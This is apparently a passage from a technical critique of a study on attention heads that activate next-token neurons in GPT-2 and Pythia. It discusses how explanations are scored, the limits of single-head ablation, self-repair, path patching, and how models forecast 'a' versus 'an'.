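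The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. They recommend testing explanations on several datasets.

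Neo and colleagues reply that next-token neurons are more likely to behave consistently, since each promotes a particular token regardless of context. They also note that each head's prompts come from a mix of datasets. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in a specific kind of text.

The first argument is about what the neuron does, while GPT-4's explanations describe when the heads activate it. A neuron can promote " number" in every dataset even if a head activates it in different contexts in each. The second argument is stronger, but mixing datasets does not test an explanation on each one separately. The test prompts also came from The Pile, so a good score does not show that an explanation would hold for other texts. The small gap between next-token and random neurons in GPT-2 Large raises the same concern as the random directions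 in BERT.

### The score by the standards of later work

Two methods of scoring explanations now dominate, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model predicts a unit's activation at each token. In detection, which Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI developed, the model decides whether a whole text activates the unit. Researchers mostly apply these methods to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The head explanation score is a form of detection.

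Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. They drew 10 activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The typical detection score was about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. Neo, Cohen and Barez used far fewer texts, but their task was harder in one respect. All the prompts for a given head strongly activate the same next-token neuron, so GPT-4 has to distinguish contexts in which the model is predicting the same word. In detection, the non-activating texts are usually random, and an explanation that only names the right word can score well, so the mean scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

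Using only max-activating prompts is a greater weakness. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on a feature's highest activations were often too narrow, missing many of the texts that activated it less strongly. For one feature, an explanation based on top examples described buffers as things that separate or protect. Another, based on a wider sample, also covered the related words "buff" and "Buffy", and its detection score was 0.93 instead of 0.74. Testing only on top examples would have hidden this difference, and the head explanation score would miss similar differences for the same reason.

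Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the printed formula can also fail to penalise explanations that are too narrow. They tested 18 measures by starting with correct labels of which inputs contain a concept, then altering them. They removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, or doubled the number by adding random ones to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. The printed formula, which they call inverse balanced accuracy, fell for only 64% of units when labels were missing and for 99.5% when there were extra labels. The average of the true rates had the opposite problem, falling for 99% of units when labels were missing but only 54% when there were extra labels. Five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive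 predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.

Oikarinen and colleagues did not study attention heads, but their tests apply to any unit that can be reduced to one number per input, and the head attribution score does this for heads. They traced most of the failures to units that are rarely active. In their simulations, both versions of the score passed when the unit was active on at least 10% of inputs. The heads here are active on 25% to 75% of the prompts used to explain them, so the bias should matter less. But this balance comes from the choice of prompts, and the score doesn't measure how often an explanation would wrongly predict activity in ordinary text.

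Switching to F1 would still let constant answers score well. With 7 active prompts out of 10, answering "active" every time gives an F1 score of 0.82. Correlation would at least make constant answers detectable, because it is undefined for them.

The small test set is another concern. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features from Pythia 160M, using different random selections of texts. Only about 18% of the variation in detection scores came from stable differences between features. Average scores were much steadier, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. If the same is true of attention heads, Neo, Cohen and Barez's mean scores are more trustworthy than any ranking of individual heads or judgment about which heads are well explained.

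A prediction can be accurate without depending on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests in which language models judged whether marked words in a text fit the explanation of a GPT-2 Small feature. Most of the activating texts had been cut so that the strongest activation was in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, although Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked. Chen found no sign that the models had used this shortcut, but only a few cases could have revealed it.

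Chen recommends reporting the best result a rule can achieve without the explanation, and checking that the score falls sharply when explanations are swapped between units. In one such test, on texts cut at random positions, a Llama model's predictions had a correlation of 0.194 with the true activations when it was given the right explanations, and 0.019 when it was given the wrong ones. For the attention heads, the obvious rule to try is prompt length, but Neo and colleagues report neither a length rule nor a test with swapped explanations. Their random-neuron baseline does not replace these checks, because GPT-4 still received an explanation written for each head. It is therefore unknown how much of the mean score of 0.575 in GPT-2 Large comes from the explanations.

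## Testing whether the heads drive the prediction

A high head attribution score shows that a head helps activate a neuron, but the model might predict the same word without that head. To test this, Neo and colleagues ran test prompts through the three GPT-2 models normally and then with one head's output set to zero. They measured how far the probability of the neuron's token fell, and compared the drop on prompts where the head was active with the drop on prompts where it was inactive.

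### The ablation results

In all three models, the probability fell more on the active prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the active and inactive prompts gave p-values of $1.02 \times 10^{-5}$ for GPT-2 Small, $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ for Medium and $2.09 \times 10^{-23}$ for Large. Neo, Cohen and Barez report no ablation for Pythia, so their only evidence there is attribution scores and GPT-4's explanations.

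The changes were small compared with the original probabilities, as Neo and colleagues acknowledge. The plot of the results covers changes of up to 0.06 in either direction, and the paper gives no averages. The plot also cuts off outliers, which hides any prompts on which a single head mattered a great deal. Those would be the most interesting cases.

The tiny p-values do not conflict with this. The test depends on $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and on the number of observations. With two large groups of $n$ independent observations each,

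$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$

The paper does not report the number of observations per group, so the p-value for GPT-2 Large could come from a gap of 0.2 with about 1,300 observations per group or a gap of 0.05 with about 21,000. The p-value also does not depend on the scale of the changes, so dividing every change in probability by 100 would leave it the same. The falling p-values do not show that heads matter more in larger models, because GPT-2 Large had the most neurons and heads to test and therefore probably the most observations.

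Changes in probability can understate a head's effect. If removing a head halves the odds of a token, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.33, but a probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.90. The model is probably already confident on prompts that strongly activate a next-token neuron, so changes in logits would have been more informative.

The meaning of the labels "active" and "inactive" is also unclear. Neo and colleagues present the ablation as a check on GPT-4's explanations, but the plot's caption suggests that they sorted the prompts by the heads' actual activity. If so, the experiment tests the head attribution score and provides no evidence about the explanations.

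### Why removing one head changes so little

Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over when one is removed. They tested neither idea, but both are plausible. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer can cause another to increase its effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single heads. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Several models compensated in this way for many of their later-layer heads, but usually only in part, and the amount varied widely from token to token.

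GPT-2 also compensates for zeroed heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. The model offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop, and 0.51 logits of that recovery came from changes in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers.

Compensation can occur without a spare component switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components oppose a signal even in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. In the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

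Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one, and tested how well this ranking identified eight known backup heads. The ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. Neo and colleagues could have removed all the active heads for a neuron together.

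Another, simpler explanation, which they do not discuss, is that an active head may supply only a small part of the neuron's input. Recording the neuron's activation during the ablation would help to separate these possibilities. The head attribution score predicts how far the neuron's input should fall (after normalisation). A smaller fall would mean that something before the neuron compensated for the ablation. If the input fell as predicted but the token's probability barely changed, either later components compensated or the neuron had little influence.

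### Separating the neuron from other routes

Neo, Cohen and Barez take the ablation as evidence that the heads help to predict a token by activating its next-token neuron. But zeroing a head removes all of its effects. The head may also raise the token's logit directly, activate other neurons that promote the token, or change what later heads attend to, so the experiment could give the same result even if the next-token neuron played no part.

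The direct route is a particular concern because the " an" neuron's input weights partly align with the embedding of its own token. If the same is true of other next-token neurons, heads with high attribution scores will tend to raise the token's logit directly, so removing them will hurt the prediction regardless of what the neuron does.

One way to isolate the route is to remove the head's output only from the neuron's input. A researcher would first run the model normally and save the neuron's activation, $a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$. The activation without the head is

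$a' = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot (x - h) + b)$

where $h$ is the head's output, rescaled in the same way as $x$. The researcher would then run the model again with the neuron set to $a'$ and the head left intact. The direct change in the token's logit is $(a' - a)(w_{out} \cdot e_t)$, apart from the final rescaling, and the second run also captures how later layers react. Suppose the head supplies 1 of the neuron's total input of 4, and the neuron's congruence with the token is 0.5. The activation falls from about 4 to about 3, which lowers the logit by about 0.5.

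This is a form of path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* used to measure how one head affects the inputs of chosen later heads. In that paper, the researchers held all the other heads at their original outputs while computing the new inputs, so that no effect could travel through a third head.

A second test reverses this by zeroing the head everywhere while holding the neuron at its original activation. The head's effect depended on the neuron if the token's probability no longer falls, and bypassed the neuron if the probability falls as much as before. The effects measured by the two tests may not sum exactly to the head's total effect, because the model is not linear. Several neurons can also promote the same token, so holding one fixed may leave much of the effect in place. Still, both tests address the claim about the neuron, which the published ablation does not.

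### The trouble with zero

Replacing a head's output with zero is also a problem because heads rarely output zero in normal use, and later layers have learned to work with their usual outputs. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zeroing a head removes both its average output and the part that varies with the input. Substituting the average would remove only the varying part, which carries information about context.

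Zeroing can also interfere with normalisation. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and all the remaining contributions get larger. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in a token's logit $z$, when no other component responds, as

$\Delta z = \left(\dfrac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \dfrac{S}{S'} \, \Delta d$

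where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a token with a logit of 15, to which a head contributes 0.3. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.306, so the logit hardly changes. Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens that it directly promoted most. Zeroing the head raised the ratio above 1 on every one of them. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

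Whether a head seems to matter can even depend on the choice of replacement. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) studied prompts that GPT-2 Small continues with a number. Corrupting the input to two heads with noise made the model less likely to predict a number, but giving them input from a similar prompt with a different number had no effect.

To answer Neo and colleagues' question, it would be natural to replace the head's output with its output on a prompt where the same neuron fires but the head is inactive. For example, for the " number" neuron, the output of the head that responds to rankings on "peaked at number one" could be replaced with its output on "mobile number". This would remove what is specific to rankings and leave the head's general contribution roughly intact.

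### Whether the predicted word is new to the context

Neo and colleagues conclude that heads use next-token neurons to help predict a word that is associated with a context but has not appeared in it. This differs from in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern or task from the prompt. For example, an induction head can continue a made-up name that was not in the training data if the name occurred earlier in the prompt. A model that predicts " number" after "passport" instead relies on an association it learned in training, and the context only determines which association applies.

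However, the method does not exclude prompts that already contain the predicted word, and some of the paper's examples contain it. The clearest case is the heads that respond to repeated phrases. In the prompt that contains "money to go there" twice, " there" has already appeared by the time the model predicts it again. These heads may be doing the kind of copying that Neo and colleagues set out to go beyond. The paper does not report how many such heads there are.

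The " as" example has the same problem. Head 519 is active on "as early as", "as far back as" and "as high as", which all contain an earlier " as". The inactive examples given to GPT-4, including "such as" and "so long as", have no earlier " as", so the head could be responding to that word instead of to the idea of an approximate range. But it cannot only be copying, because it also activates the " number" neuron in phrases like "peaked at number one", where "number" has not yet appeared.

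In many other examples the word is new, but the context is only a set phrase. A head in GPT-2 Small and another in Pythia 160M activate " on" neurons in "and so on", and a head in GPT-2 Large activates a " together" neuron after "Taken". Counts of which words follow each other in English would be enough to predict these words. Such heads use context, but they are weak evidence that heads recognise anything beyond the last word or two.

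A few examples suggest that heads respond to a wider range of contexts. In Pythia 1.4B, a head activates an " at" neuron in both "Your capital is at risk" and "lives are at stake", which share a theme but little wording. In GPT-2 Small, the head for a " time" neuron is active in "approaches Grandma again, this time", where "again" may help make " time" more likely after "this". Neo and colleagues chose these examples because they were explainable, so the examples do not show how common such heads are.

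To find out which words a head uses, a researcher would have to look at what it attends to, and the method never does this. It would not be difficult, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, and the head attribution score splits in the same way:

$A = \sum_j \alpha_j \, (v_j \cdot w_{in})$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector it would add to the stream if it attended only to that position. If most of head 519's score on "as early as" came from the first " as", the explanation about ranges would be doubtful. Even splitting the score by position would not always identify the original source, because information from earlier words may have moved to a later position before the head attends there.

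### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining why a head attends to one position and not another, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of interpretable features. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at the position it may attend to. The score therefore splits into one term for each pair of features from the two positions.

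Their first example is a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier analysis had shown only that the model attended to "Sally". The new method showed that the heads involved attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features, but only in the calculation of where certain heads attend. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

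This experiment required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads at once. When the researchers prevented the other heads from changing their attention, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating. So it is not surprising that zeroing one head in GPT-2 has a small effect.

In another of their examples, the model predicts a word that is not in the prompt. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (large). A limited group of heads connects the features for "small" to those for "large", and they attend to the right place partly because of features that represent the idea of an opposite. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit". This is better evidence for Neo and colleagues' general idea than their own ablation, because it identifies the information that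 the heads use and shows that changing it changes the answer.

The method explains the score for each position separately, but the final attention weights depend on competition among all positions. Kamath and colleagues also label each head by its role on one prompt, but they expect heads to have further roles across a wider range of text.

### Heads that work together

Context can also be a property of a whole passage. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely. Like Neo and colleagues, Gibson took the dot product of each head's output with a neuron's input weights, but then divided it by the normalisation factor and added up the results for all six heads. Because these heads attend to most words in a similar way, their combined effect on a neuron is close to a weighted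 sum, in which each word of the surrounding text raises or lowers the neuron's input by a fixed amount.

Gibson could calculate these amounts from the model's weights and a single sample text, which was enough to find more than 100 neurons that respond to broad properties of a text. One distinguishes British from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "centre" raise its activation, while "color", "center" and "program" lower it. This neuron had not fired on the sample text, so a search for max-activating prompts in that text would have missed it. On 1,000 other texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones and left about 14% of the variance unexplained.

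Neo and colleagues' rule for active heads is poorly suited to detecting such combined effects. If six of the layer's 12 heads contributed equally to a neuron and the others contributed nothing, no head would count as active, and removing any one of the six would reduce their combined effect by only a sixth. Gibson's results cover only neurons in the first layer of one model, with the current word fixed as " the", and those neurons are not next-token neurons. Whether heads also combine in this way to activate next-token neurons in late layers is unknown.

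### Choosing "a" or "an" from a word not yet written

Context matters in a different way for the original " an" neuron, because the right article depends on a word that the model has not yet produced. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on descriptions of 108 professions and 350 other nouns. One prompt ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and the right continuation is "an accountant". All the models usually chose "a" when it was right. When "an" was right, the two smallest models still always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

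In the successful cases, the researchers found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when it was correct. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, but doing the same to random features did not. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun features had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models favour "a" by default.

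Hanna and Ameisen also ran the kind of test the GPT-2 study lacks. They changed the noun features again while holding all the model's other features fixed, so the noun features could affect the article only directly. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an", which play much the same role as next-token neurons. This supports the idea of an intermediate unit that turns context into a particular word, although the experiment did not trace which heads carried the information.

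Kim and Lee found the same kind of forecast in ordinary text. They trained a linear map on Wikipedia sentences to predict the model's internal state at the article from its state one position earlier. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the word after the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time at best. In Llama 3.3 70B the figure was 81.8%, compared with 45.1% for words after randomly chosen tokens. These figures cover only cases where the model's top predictions for both the article and the word after it were right, so they overstate how often a model forecasts the word in general.

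To test whether the models use the forecast, Kim and Lee changed the internal state along a single direction, which represents whether the coming word begins with a vowel sound. At the layer where this change worked best, it switched the article in 84–90% of cases in the smaller models and 86.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. They note that their method does not reveal the exact computation that produces the forecast.

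These findings complicate the search for the contexts that activate a neuron. Prompts that lead to " an" may have no phrase or topic in common. They may share only that the word likely to follow " an" begins with a vowel sound, and that word may not appear in any of the prompts. GPT-4 would have to guess it for each prompt to see the pattern. It is less certain that GPT-2 Large makes such forecasts, since the Qwen models of similar size failed Hanna and Ameisen's test. The prompt that led to the discovery of the " an" neuron already contained the word "apple", so the model may not have needed to come up with the noun.
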